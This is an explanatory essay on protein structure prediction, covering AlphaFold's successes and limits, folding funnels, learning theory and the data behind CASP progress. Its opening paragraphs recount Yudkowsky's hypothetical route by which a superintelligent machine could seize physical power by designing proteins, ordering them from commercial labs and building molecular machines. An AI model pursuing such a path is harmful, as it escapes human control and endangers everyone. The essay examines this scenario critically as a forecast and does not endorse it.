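In the chapter, Yudkowsky considers how a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person might gain power over the physical world. He says he doesn't know the shortest route, but offers "one imaginable fast pathway". In it, the machine solves protein folding well enough to design proteins with chosen functions, orders them from commercial laboratories, and uses them to build successively better molecular machines. He guesses that this would take about a week once the machine could solve protein folding, and adds that if one path were blocked, the machine would choose another.

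This only partly supports his 2021 statement that he was on record as expecting superintelligences to crack protein folding. The chapter presents it as something such a machine might well do, but gives no probability or date, and the wider argument doesn't depend on it. The task in the chapter is also to design a protein that performs a desired chemical function. AlphaFold 2 can't do that, so its success in 2020 was not the event the chapter describes.

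In 2023 Yudkowsky said that in 2008 he had thought structure prediction was the hardest or least likely step on the route, and had argued only that a superintelligence could solve special cases, chosen because they fold in especially predictable ways. The chapter doesn't mention this restriction, but the two are compatible because a designer can choose easy sequences. Yudkowsky may also have made the point elsewhere in 2008.

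There was good evidence for the narrower claim by 2008. In 2003, David Baker's group had designed Top7, a 93-amino-acid protein with a fold never seen in nature. Its measured structure matched the design to within about 1.2 ångströms. If human researchers could do this for one case they chose, a superintelligence could presumably do it for more.

But the more cautious the 2008 claim was, the less AlphaFold 2 supports it, because AlphaFold 2 predicted ordinary natural proteins and was nowhere near superintelligent. Yudkowsky says his critics' style of reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold 2, so they should be slow to say what a superintelligence can't do. This is fair, but the surprise of AlphaFold 2's success also counts against his own sense of the difficulty. His reasons why natural proteins looked hard, such as many weak forces in balance and fragile intermediate states, are much the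 same as those that worried the sceptics.

The 2013 discussion is better evidence of foresight. Seven years before the event, it included a reason that other people could check and that applies to natural proteins.

### Whether only evolution's proteins are easy

On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, a user named milanrosko criticized the argument in *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a post that appears to date from 2025.

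According to the critique, evolution kept the sequences that fold and discarded the rest. It had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success doesn't show that folding is easy in general, or that anyone could predict it with a practical amount of computing. The surviving sequences are a tiny, orderly set, with a few thousand families of folds and many reused parts. AlphaFold 2 therefore solved a promise problem, in which all inputs come from a restricted set and the solver may fail on anything else. On this view, Yudkowsky is right that AlphaFold 2's success was unsurprising, but the reason is the small size of the set and the amount of data about it.

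This is a good objection to step 6, and the one-in-10²⁰ calculation supports it. Known structures help predict new natural ones because natural proteins are related by descent and therefore similar.

But complexity theory doesn't support milanrosko's further claim that a solver specialised to evolution's proteins is "guaranteed to fail" without the promise. A promise only means that results on other inputs aren't guaranteed. A machine built to read typed postcodes, for example, may also read neat handwriting. The hard instances behind the NP-hardness proofs also need not include any protein that a chemist would want to make.

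A reader made a similar point, and milanrosko replied that the argument rests on entropy, roughly the variety among the instances, rather than on NP-hardness. On this view, the variety can grow without limit as instances are added, until the numbers stored in a trained model no longer contain the information it needs. This would be right if every new kind of protein needed its own entry in the model. But one rule can cover unlimited cases, which is why a few lines of code can multiply any two numbers. The same physics governs all proteins, so a model that had learned enough of it could handle sequences unlike any in nature, though only experiments can show how much AlphaFold has learned.

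### Folding funnels

Physical chemists explain why natural proteins are easy cases by picturing a landscape in which each location is a possible shape of the protein chain. The height is that shape's free energy, which combines its energy with a measure of how freely the chain and the surrounding water can move. For most random sequences the landscape is rugged, because the forces between amino acids conflict. Bringing one pair together may pull another apart, so the chain can get stuck in any of many valleys of similar depth.

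In 1987 Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes proposed that natural proteins have unusually few of these conflicts. Their landscapes slope towards the folded shape from almost every direction, like a funnel with bumpy sides, so the chain reaches that shape without searching through all the others.

The slope doesn't have to be steep. Suppose each of the 100 amino acids in Levinthal's chain can take three positions, one of which is correct. If all positions have equal energy, the whole chain is correct 1/3¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Now suppose each correct position has 4kT less energy than the other two, where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. The fraction becomes 1/(1 + 2e⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 2.7%. This model leaves out all conflict between amino acids, which real proteins have reduced but not eliminated.

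A deep funnel also makes a protein's shape easier to predict. If the folded shape is 10 units of energy below the next-lowest shape, a crude model whose energy estimates are off by up to 4 units for each shape will still rank the right one first. If the gap is only 1 unit, the same model can easily rank a wrong shape first. AlphaFold doesn't explicitly calculate energies like this, but a sequence that strongly favours one shape probably also contains clearer evidence of that shape for a neural network to use.

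Funnels therefore suggest a different boundary between easy and hard proteins from the critique's. A designed protein with a large energy gap should be easy to predict even though evolution never produced it, and a natural protein with two almost equally stable shapes should be hard to predict.

### Tests on unusual proteins

The structures of designed proteins do seem fairly easy to predict. In 2020 Baker's group and colleagues described trRosetta, a network trained only on natural proteins, which consistently gave higher probabilities to the structures of designed proteins than to those of natural ones. A network that could only work on proteins produced by evolution could not have done this. However, the designs with known structures are mostly the successful ones. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick,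 2026) cites studies in which sequences from AlphaFold-based design software looked well folded on the computer but failed to fold or work in the laboratory.

AlphaFold has more difficulty predicting the structures of natural proteins with few known relatives. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 reported that accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment contained fewer than about 30 related sequences. These proteins have survived natural selection just as others have, but AlphaFold has less information about them.

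Fold-switching proteins, which may make up 4–5% of all proteins, are harder still. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reviews a test on 92 of them whose second fold was in AlphaFold's training data. Researchers generated about 300,000 structures and found the second fold for 35% of the proteins. They found it for one of seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data. The gap could be due to chance, since a method with a true success rate of 35% would get one or none out of seven 23% of the time.

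Schafer and Porter's own test is stronger evidence because it compares two versions of the network on the same proteins. AlphaFold 2 found the second fold of six out of seven fold-switching proteins. A version whose training data lacked those folds found only one of the seven, and would have found none under a stricter accuracy standard.

These results fit the boundary suggested by funnels better than the one in the critique. Fold switchers are natural proteins, yet AlphaFold often misses their second fold, while it easily predicts the structures of some proteins that never existed in nature. The results also show that AlphaFold's success depends partly on whether it has seen a similar structure before, which the funnel doesn't explain.

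Feldman and colleagues tested sequences that evolution would probably have discarded. They took 200 proteins and replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage. They used AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, to predict the structures of the original and damaged sequences. They compared the predictions using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is at least 0.5 when two structures have the same general fold.

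AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold, on average, for single-chain proteins with 40% of their amino acids replaced. It did so for more than 40% of proteins with several chains. Deleting 10% of a single chain also left the predicted fold unchanged in the great majority of cases. With 20% of the amino acids replaced, the average confidence score was 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for high confidence. The predictions also changed little when the team mutated 15 fold-switching proteins in regions where earlier experiments had shown that mutations trigger the switch.

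Nobody made the damaged proteins in a laboratory, so their real structures are unknown. A few may keep their original fold, but most are very unlikely to after such heavy damage. AlphaFold 3 seems to have learned that similar sequences have similar shapes, the same regularity Yudkowsky's argument relies on, and to apply it well beyond where it holds.

The alignment may be part of the cause, because a damaged protein's relatives still carry the pattern of the original fold. ESMFold, a less accurate program that doesn't use alignments, changed its predictions much sooner. The training data may also contribute, because they consist almost entirely of stable, natural proteins and include hardly any sequences that don't fold. AlphaFold 3's confidence in single-chain proteins was also higher when the training data contained a similar structure, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39). But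 AlphaFold 3 was just as insensitive to damage in the 100 proteins with no close relatives in the training data as in the other 100.

This study is the best evidence for the critique. But the damaged sequences probably have no deep energy funnel, so the study doesn't show that AlphaFold would fail on every stable protein that never evolved.

### Whether computers can learn whatever nature produces

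Yudkowsky's argument is one of several that draw conclusions about a problem from nature's success in solving it. If nature does something, then no law of physics forbids it. If evolution reached a solution by small steps, then similar designs must perform somewhat similarly. Such arguments can justify confidence that a goal is possible, but they give almost no indication of when people will achieve it. People had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

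In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Demis Hassabis made the much stronger conjecture that an ordinary, non-quantum computer can efficiently learn to model any pattern found in nature. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences in 2026, he reasons that most natural things have a stable structure that has survived over time, so there should be a pattern for a neural network to learn. His examples are the behaviour of a cell, the shape of a mountain and the orbit of a planet. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, July 2025) that he was working with a few colleagues on whether learnable natural systems call for a new class in complexity theory.

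Cryptography shows that such a claim can't hold for every process a computer can run quickly. AES, a standard cipher, runs quickly for anyone with the key. But *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can learn from examples how AES turns inputs into outputs. More generally, *Learning with Simulators* (2026) cites a result by Hirahara and Nanashima that arbitrary sequences from processes with limited running time are learnable if one-way functions, which cryptography depends on, don't exist. If cryptography is secure, these functions do exist.

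Hassabis can reasonably reply that ciphers are not natural, since people designed them to be hard to learn. AlphaFold's success also doesn't conflict with secure cryptography. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that the limits concern guaranteed learning of unrestricted circuits, and that the methods people use in practice are not known to offer such guarantees. But if ciphers don't count as natural, the conjecture needs a definition of "natural" that doesn't simply exclude whatever turns out to be hard. Survival also doesn't always favour learnable patterns, since a moth that dodges unpredictably is harder for a bat to catch.

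Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, raises a separate problem he calls computational irreducibility. Even someone who knows a system's exact rules may have no quicker way to find out what it will do than to work through every step. Proteins with funnels are easier to predict because the chain reaches the same shape from many starting points, so a predictor can skip the path. Orbits are harder to predict over long periods, although Hassabis uses one as an example. According to the astronomer Jacques Laskar, an error of 15 metres in Earth's position today would grow to about 150 metres in 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. A computer can therefore learn the orbit for the next 10 million years and still be unable to predict where Earth will be in 100 million.

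"Learn" is also ambiguous. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) considers the most serious drawback of a standard theory of learning to be its assumption that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption fits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not Einstein, whose theories covered phenomena unlike any that people had observed. A network trained on centuries of planetary positions might predict next year's very well and still have no basis for saying how the planets would move if the Sun disappeared, which a physicist could work out without having seen an example.

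## How data and preprocessing change a problem

Work done before a new instance arrives, which computer scientists call preprocessing, can make a problem much easier than it looks to someone who imagines solving every case from scratch. For example, once AlphaFold 2 has an alignment of related sequences, it can predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids in about a minute. But Jumper, Evans and colleagues had first trained the network for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, using structures that had each taken biologists months or years to measure (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021).

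### Advice

In complexity theory, the idealised form of preprocessing is advice, a stored string that an algorithm receives along with each input. The string can depend on the input's length but not on the input itself, so all inputs of the same length share it. The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve with a reasonably short string of this kind. In the standard definition, which *Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* (2025) gives, a problem L is in P/poly if there is a polynomial-time algorithm A and, for every length n, an advice string αₙ whose own length is at most polynomial in n, such that

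A(x, αₙ) = L(x) for every input x of length n.

Without the limit on its length, the advice could simply list the answers to all 2ⁿ inputs, and every problem would count as easy.

The definition of P/poly doesn't limit the computation needed to produce the advice, or even require that the advice be computable. Suppose someone numbers all computer programs, and the answer for every input of length n is whether program n ever stops running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can work this out for every program. The problem is still in P/poly, because the advice for each length can be a single bit that gives the answer. *Shadows of quantum machine learning* (2023) treats P/poly as physically unrealistic for this reason, and defines a narrower class in which a quantum computer has to generate the advice in polynomial time. *On Bounded Advice Classes* (2024) studies other limits on the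 machine that produces the advice.

Mathematicians can also prove that good advice exists without finding any. The classic example is Adleman's theorem, which *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) summarises as showing that randomness doesn't help an algorithm that already has advice. If a fast algorithm flips coins and is usually right, repeating it and taking the majority answer can push its chance of error on any one n-bit input below 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, so a random sequence of flips produces, on average, less than half an error across all of them. Some sequences must therefore produce no errors, and any of these can serve as the advice.

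A training set is a restricted kind of advice, consisting only of solved examples. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (2020) defines a class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve with such a set, and proves that the class lies inside P/poly. It illustrates what the data add with a problem in which each answer depends on an easy property of the input and on a yes-or-no fact that is very hard to compute but is the same for all inputs of that length. An algorithm that sees one solved example can compute the easy property, compare it with the answer, and deduce the hard fact. It can then solve every other input of that length without doing the hard computation.

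Similarly, nobody could calculate how the forces in a long protein chain balance, but the proteins in a laboratory had already folded into their shapes, so biologists only had to measure those shapes.

### How a trained model differs

A trained network looks a lot like an algorithm with advice. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it uses the same weights for every new protein. Most of the cost came before the first prediction, and most of that was for measuring protein structures in the laboratory. The computational biologist who blogs as couteiral estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that the training run would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) held around 140,000 structures in 2018. Even if each had cost only $1,000 to measure, which is surely far too low, the data would have cost 1,750 times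 as much as the run.

The comparison with P/poly fails on accuracy, because a P/poly algorithm must be right on every input. AlphaFold 2 is only usually right, and only on the kinds of protein it was built for, so it is closer to an algorithm for a promise problem, which may fail outside a restricted set of inputs. P/poly also lets the advice grow as inputs grow without limit, whereas a trained network has a fixed size.

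Training also has to find the weights, by adjusting them step by step to fit the examples. Weights that solve a problem may exist even if no known training method can find them. A proof that short advice exists is therefore weak evidence that a network will learn the task.

Advice probably can't make NP-hard problems easy in the worst case. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if short advice made every problem in NP easy, a hierarchy of apparently harder classes would collapse to its second level, which few experts expect. So if a problem is NP-hard and its hardest instances do arise, even years of preprocessing will probably not help. Training data help when the instances that arise are easier than the worst case, by showing what those instances have in common.

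### From hardness to machine learning in quantum chemistry

Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, use advice to argue that chemists should put machine learning first. Chemists want to know the lowest energy a molecule's electrons can have, because it helps determine how the molecule behaves. The computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so most chemists use approximations such as density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of electrons at each point in space. DFT depends on a formula, called a functional, whose exact form nobody knows.

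Their argument has six steps:

1. Finding the lowest energy of a general quantum system is at least as hard as everything in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Even a quantum computer probably can't do it efficiently in every case.
2. Stored knowledge can replace computing time. P/poly is the formal version of this trade, and a network's weights are the advice.
3. Nobody knows whether the molecules that chemists care about are as hard as the general case.
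4. Machine learning is the better bet either way. If the molecules are hard, compact formulas will fail. If they are easier but follow no simple formula, a network can learn an approximation. If a simple formula exists, machine learning may help to find it.
5. The record suggests that no simple formula exists. Chemists have produced more than 400 functionals without converging on one, and a study of 128 of them found that their electron densities had become less accurate since about 2000, even as their energies improved.
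6. Protein folding was NP-hard too, and AlphaFold 2 solved it with learned knowledge.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. Every problem in NP is also in QMA, so by Karp and Lipton's result, short advice almost certainly can't solve a QMA-hard problem in the worst case. If the molecules that matter are that hard, step 4 is wrong about machine learning, because the networks will fail along with the formulas. Recommending machine learning makes sense only if real molecules are easier than the general case, and the hardness proof gives no reason to think they are.

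Sargsyan and Hsu give a separate reason. There are somewhere between 10³³ and 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules, yet networks with 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters predict their energies with useful accuracy. They conclude that chemistry is full of regularities, such as an atom being affected mainly by its near neighbours. This is good evidence that the problem is tractable, but regularity can also help people who write formulas by hand, as with Newton's law of gravity, which covers an unlimited number of orbits with a single constant.

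The practical record in step 5 is the best part of the argument. Networks that imitate DFT now run 10,000 to a million times faster than DFT, with competitive accuracy. Attempts to replace the functional have had more mixed results. DM21, a functional learned by a neural network, did very well on benchmarks, but few chemists use it, partly because its calculations often fail to converge for transition metals.

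AlphaFold 2 is a weaker precedent than Sargsyan and Hsu suggest. They cite Fraenkel's hardness proof, which is about charged frameworks on a grid, and AlphaFold 2 didn't solve that problem. It also learned from measured structures, whereas the large databases in quantum chemistry consist mainly of calculated answers. A network trained on DFT results will also learn DFT's errors. This matters most for molecules with strongly correlated electrons, whose motions depend on each other so much that the standard approximations fail. Chemists most need help with these molecules, but there are the fewest reliable answers to learn from. Sargsyan and Hsu hope that quantum computers will eventually supply those answers.

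Chemists can also train networks without solved examples. Any trial description of the electrons gives an energy at or above the true minimum, so a network can improve by finding descriptions with lower energy. Several groups train networks this way, with good results on some difficult molecules. AlphaFold 2's use of an archive of solved cases is therefore a weak precedent for this method.

### Estimating what the data leave out

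For problems that do depend on solved cases, a forecaster can audit the data before anyone succeeds. The main question is how often a new instance will be of a kind that the data already contain. Alan Turing worked out a simple estimate during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953:

unseen share ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 protein structures, and 50 folds (overall shapes) appear only once. The estimate is then that about 5% of the next structures will have a fold the archive lacks.

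If a structure picked at random from the 1,000 had arrived last, it would have looked new only when no other structure shared its fold, which is true of 50 in 1,000. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many folds exist in nature, but we also can't use it to work out how many are missing. The unseen 5% could consist of ten folds or of ten thousand very rare ones.

For proteins, biologists could measure the same quantity directly from the record of PDB deposits. *The protein structure prediction problem could be solved using the current PDB* (Zhang and Skolnick, 2005) reports that 27% of new entries in 1995 had a fold not yet in the archive. By 2001 the figure was 5%. A biologist who expected this decline to continue could have predicted that at least 19 in 20 new entries would have a fold already in the archive.

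That prediction is about entries, though, and the PDB is not a random sample of proteins. Biologists prefer to measure proteins that matter for medicine, form good crystals, or resemble ones they have already solved. Human proteins made up 17% of entries in 1995 and 27% by 2020, according to *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, although humans are one species among millions. Laboratories also measure the same protein many times, for instance with different drugs attached.

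Repeats alone could have produced the whole fall. Suppose that in 1995 biologists deposited structures of 100 proteins new to the archive, and 27 had new folds. Suppose that in 2001 they deposited another 100 such structures, again with 27 new folds, plus 440 structures of proteins already in the archive. New folds would then make up 27 of 540 entries, or 5%, even though proteins new to the archive were as likely as before to have a new fold. Repeats probably didn't cause all of the real fall, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

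A better audit would merge near-identical proteins before counting. It would also sample from the population that people want predictions for, such as genes picked at random from a genome, and check how many have a relative with a known structure. Even this audit would have a gap, because nobody can assign a fold to a protein when every attempt to measure its structure has failed.

Comparing the number of known structures with the number of known sequences would have been even more misleading. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, calculate that biologists had measured structures for 2% of known protein sequences in 2004, 0.7% in 2010 and less than 0.1% in 2021. By January 2026 there were about 251,000 structures for 203 million sequences, according to *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition*. By that ratio, the data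 got steadily worse during the years when prediction improved most. The ratio fell because sequencing became cheap, and most of the new sequences belonged to relatives of proteins that biologists already knew.

### Templates that existed but nobody could find

Zhang and Skolnick asked whether the PDB of 2003 already contained a usable template for every small protein. A template is a protein with a similar shape whose structure has already been measured. Biologists had long predicted structures by finding a template and adapting it, which worked well when the two proteins had similar sequences but poorly when fewer than about 30% of their amino acids matched.

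They took 1,489 proteins, each 41 to 200 amino acids long with a single compact unit, or domain. For each one they searched a library of 3,575 other structures, excluding any whose sequence matched the target's by more than 25%, and found a similar structure every time. On average, the templates matched 82% of the target's chain to within 2.5 ångströms, although only 13% of the amino acids in the matched parts were the same. A program called TASSER then cut pieces from the best templates, rearranged them and filled the gaps. The best of five full-length models for each protein had an average error of 2.25 ångströms, and 97% of the proteins had a model within 4 ångströms.

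These are remarkable figures for 2005, but Zhang and Skolnick found the templates by comparing the library with the target's known structure. Someone making a real prediction has only the sequence, and may be unable to find a suitable template even if the library contains one. The known structure also showed which parts of the template corresponded to which parts of the target, and this matching is often harder to get right than the choice of template.

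The study therefore showed that the templates existed, but not that anyone could find them from a sequence, a limit reflected in the words "could be solved" in its title. Zhang himself wrote with Pearce in 2021 that template methods had still not achieved this in practice, because programs made too many mistakes recognising distant relatives.

The test proteins also came from the PDB, so they shared its biases. Zhang and Skolnick partly addressed this by testing proteins that the organisers of the CASP blind test had classed as having new folds. They found partial matches even for these, and the top-ranked models had an average error of 2.87 ångströms.

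For a forecaster in 2005, the result made the problem look much smaller. The library had only 3,575 templates, compared with the 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes in Levinthal's count. Each template can line up with a sequence in a huge number of ways, so the remaining search was still large. But the result was good published evidence, 15 years before AlphaFold 2, that the shapes of most small proteins were variations on known ones. It supported the claim that structure prediction was solvable, though it didn't indicate when someone would find the recognition method.

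### How related sequences reveal contacts

The information that made recognition possible came mostly from sequences. Positions that change together in an alignment tend to touch, because a mutation at one can make up for a harmful mutation at the other. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 attracts a negatively charged one at position 80. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other and the protein is less stable until another mutation makes position 80 positive. Across thousands of species, the two positions will tend to have opposite charges.

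Positions can also change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will be correlated too. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between A and B and also between B and C. If A and C have no direct link, their correlation will be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Subtracting the 0.36 that B explains leaves zero, which correctly suggests that A and C don't touch. In a real protein every position has several neighbours, so a program has to separate direct from indirect links for all pairs at once. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs, and with only a few dozen sequences, many pairs will look correlated by chance.

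Biologists proposed the idea in 1994, according to couteiral, but it became useful only in the 2010s, when better statistics and much larger sequence databases arrived. Two amino acids usually count as in contact if they are within 8 ångströms of each other. Even a few contacts between distant parts of the chain rule out most possible shapes.

Early versions of the method used no measured structures. An audit that counted only the structures in the PDB would therefore have missed the faster-growing half of the useful data. Some of the new sequences came from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without identifying the organisms. DeepMind assembled one database of 2.2 billion protein sequences from such sources and from standard collections.

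AlphaFold 2 does much worse with fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than about 100 makes little further difference. When Jumper and colleagues repeated their 2020 CASP predictions without one large metagenomic database, the average score fell by 0.4 points out of 100. Removing a different one instead lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. Presumably those few had enough related sequences with either database, but too few with neither.

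The same threshold explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Pearce and Zhang report that AlphaFold 2's accuracy in that test had little correlation with the number of related sequences. This would happen if most of the test proteins had more related sequences than the threshold, even though AlphaFold 2 would probably do badly on a protein with only five.

### Retraining on less data

Outsiders could not at first test whether AlphaFold 2 needed the whole PDB, because DeepMind released the trained network but not the training code. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt that code, confirmed that their version matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and then retrained it on much smaller datasets.

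Some of the sets were random samples of the roughly 132,000 protein chains in the full set, and others left out whole families of shapes. The scores below are all for the same collection of nearly 200 recent proteins. They use a measure called lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby amino acids.

| Training data | Number of chains | lDDT |
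|---|---|---|
| Full set, early in training | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 10% of folds | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| 5% of folds | about 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Almost only helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Almost only sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

Training on less than 8% of the chains gave a score within 0.02 of that from the full set. With 1,000 chains, the network scored slightly higher than the first AlphaFold, which was trained on more than 100,000 chains and scored 0.62 in the 2018 CASP test. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2's design made it about 100 times more efficient with data than its predecessor. That factor is approximate, because the two scores come from different sets of proteins, and the CASP proteins may have been harder.

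Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. Training on a random sample of 1,000 chains worked better than training on 2,000 chains drawn from 5% of the folds. But the networks also did surprisingly well on shapes that were rare in their training data. One trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices still predicted the rough course of the flat sheets in other proteins, though not precisely enough for standard software to identify them as sheets.

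The small runs reduced only the number of structures. The network still received a full alignment for every protein, and Ahdritz and colleagues point out that alignments already contain a great deal of structural information. The network learned to turn alignments into shapes, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 examples would be enough for a problem that has nothing like an alignment.

The runs also stopped early. Trained to completion on the full set, OpenFold scores about 0.91 on the same proteins, compared with 0.83 in the table. A network trained on 10,000 chains might have levelled off before reaching 0.91. Much of AlphaFold 2's value to biologists lies in the fine detail that separates a score of 0.83 from one of 0.91.

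Skolnick, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *AlphaFold 2*, had explained the network's success differently. Skolnick, who had worked with Zhang on the 2005 study, described the network as a very sophisticated way of recognising folds, which works because the PDB's library of single-domain structures is complete. On this view, AlphaFold 2 finally learned to find the templates that the earlier study had shown to exist. A year later, the same group's *AF2Complex predicts direct physical interactions in multimeric proteins with deep learning* (Gao, Nakajima An and colleagues, 2022) named the abundance of known sequences as a second cause.

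The network still scored 0.57, not far below the first AlphaFold, when trained on only 5% of the folds in a standard classification (about 64 of 1,385). This suggests that it didn't need a complete library of folds, although having nearly all of them raised the score to 0.81. Results from the 2020 CASP test are also mixed. Pearce and Zhang found little correlation between the quality of AlphaFold 2's predictions and the quality of the available templates. Yet by their count, it reached experimental quality for 77% of the proteins with a recognisable template and only 35% of those without one.

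This evidence suggests that the archive was complete at a smaller scale than whole folds. Ahdritz and colleagues think the network learns mainly from local patterns, such as how a short stretch of an alignment relates to a helix or a turn. A few thousand varied proteins contain most of these local structures many times over, and the alignment shows how they fit together. Training on a full library of folds improves accuracy further.

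All the experimentally measured structures used to train AlphaFold 2 were public by 30 April 2018, two years before the test it won. A careful forecaster auditing these structures in 2018 could have concluded that they contained nearly every common fold, but could not have shown that they were sufficient, because that depends on the method. Judging by how the best network of 2018 improved with more data, the forecaster might well have decided that the Protein Data Bank was far too small.

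### Drugs and unfamiliar proteins

Since 2024, several groups have extended these networks to predict how a protein binds a ligand, a smaller molecule such as a drug. This is a good test of how much the earlier success depended on alignments. Ligands don't evolve, so they have no relatives in other species whose correlated changes could reveal which of their atoms touch the protein.

Ligands are also less regular than proteins. Proteins with nearly identical sequences usually fold alike, but nearly identical drugs can behave very differently. In couteiral's example, adding a single methyl group (one carbon atom and its hydrogens) to an experimental anti-inflammatory drug changed its potency 250-fold. Knowing how one molecule binds may therefore reveal little about how even a very similar one binds.

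*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, September 2026) measured how much such models depend on familiar proteins. It grouped 18,759 measured protein–ligand pairs by protein family and counted how many structures of each family were public by 2019. It then tested how well two openly available models, Nesso-1 and Boltz-2, predicted binding strength.

For Nesso-1, the correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.45 higher in families with more than 300 structures than in families with only one. The control was a random forest, a much simpler model, which used only the ligand's chemical features and the protein's overall mix of amino acids, and was never trained on the family it was tested on. Its accuracy did not rise with the number of structures. In families with five structures or fewer, the random forest did better than Nesso-1, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.32.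 It also scored higher than Boltz-2, but on too few pairs to rule out chance. The random forest had trained on other families from the same dataset, which may have given it a slight advantage.

In a separate experiment, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested whether the models could place a ligand in the right position. They chose 50 proteins from families with one structure and 50 from families with many. Given only each protein's sequence, Boltz-2 succeeded on 2% of the proteins from single-structure families and 66% of the others. Adding an alignment raised its success rate on the single-structure families to 46% and left the other rate at 66%.

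Much of the weakness on unfamiliar proteins therefore came from a missing input, the alignment. An alignment describes only the protein, but it can help to show where the binding site is, because evolution tends to preserve binding sites. The unfamiliar proteins may also have been inherently harder. Smina, an older program that doesn't learn from protein families, succeeded on 62% of them and 86% of the familiar ones. About the same gap remained for Boltz-2, though the comparison is rough because smina started from the protein's measured structure.

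Other tests alter the binding site to see whether a model's prediction changes. In a 2025 study that couteiral recounts, researchers took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every amino acid around the binding site with glycine, the smallest one, which removed the parts that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed the ATP exactly where it had been. When the researchers instead filled the site with bulky amino acids, the models still placed the ATP there, overlapping other atoms. A chemist would expect ATP to bind weakly or not at all in either case.

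These models have still learned some physics. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, November 2026) mapped the range of shapes to which Boltz-2 assigns high probability for several proteins and protein–ligand pairs. The model captured physically reasonable movements between shapes, but it gave too much weight to shapes close to crystal structures in its training data.

couteiral blames the slowdown since AlphaFold 2 on the field's reliance on evolutionary information, which has little to offer on ligands. Antibodies are a partial exception. The body produces them by shuffling and mutating genes, so alignments say little about how an antibody grips its target. Even so, four companies have reported models that design new antibodies with success rates from just under 10% to a little above it. couteiral suggests that this works because the designers fix most of the antibody's structure and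 leave only a few loops to predict. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, also reports that its newer, unpublished model roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases. Outsiders can't tell how much of that gain comes from the company's private data.

OpenBind, a project at the UK's national synchrotron, plans to add to the public data by measuring a couple of thousand protein–ligand structures a week at full scale, along with the binding strength of each. That is about 100,000 a year, more than five times the number in the MIRAGE dataset. A model trained on many similar ligands measured on the same protein could learn why one methyl group changes binding strength. But if the measurements cover only a few protein families, they may do little to improve predictions for unfamiliar ones, so a forecaster should count the families as well as the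 structures.

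## Forecasting the date: the record in protein structure prediction

An audit of the Protein Data Bank in 2018 could show that it already contained most of the common folds, but not when somebody would learn to recognise them from a sequence. The evidence about the date comes from CASP's past scores and from what a few people wrote beforehand.

### The scores from 1994 to 2020

Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that first-round predictions for hard targets, meaning proteins with no recognisable template, were essentially random. After the second round, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores then rose for a few years, mainly because better search programs found more distant relatives of the target proteins. Overall progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016, and some researchers wondered whether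 anyone would ever solve the problem.

The middle columns give the best team's median GDT_TS. The figures in the last column come from *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). The other figures come from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* and AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020).

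| Round | All targets | Hard targets | Contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | close to random | – |
| 2002 | about 60 | – | – |
| 2012 | about 60 | – | about 20% |
| 2016 | about 60 | about 40 | 47% |
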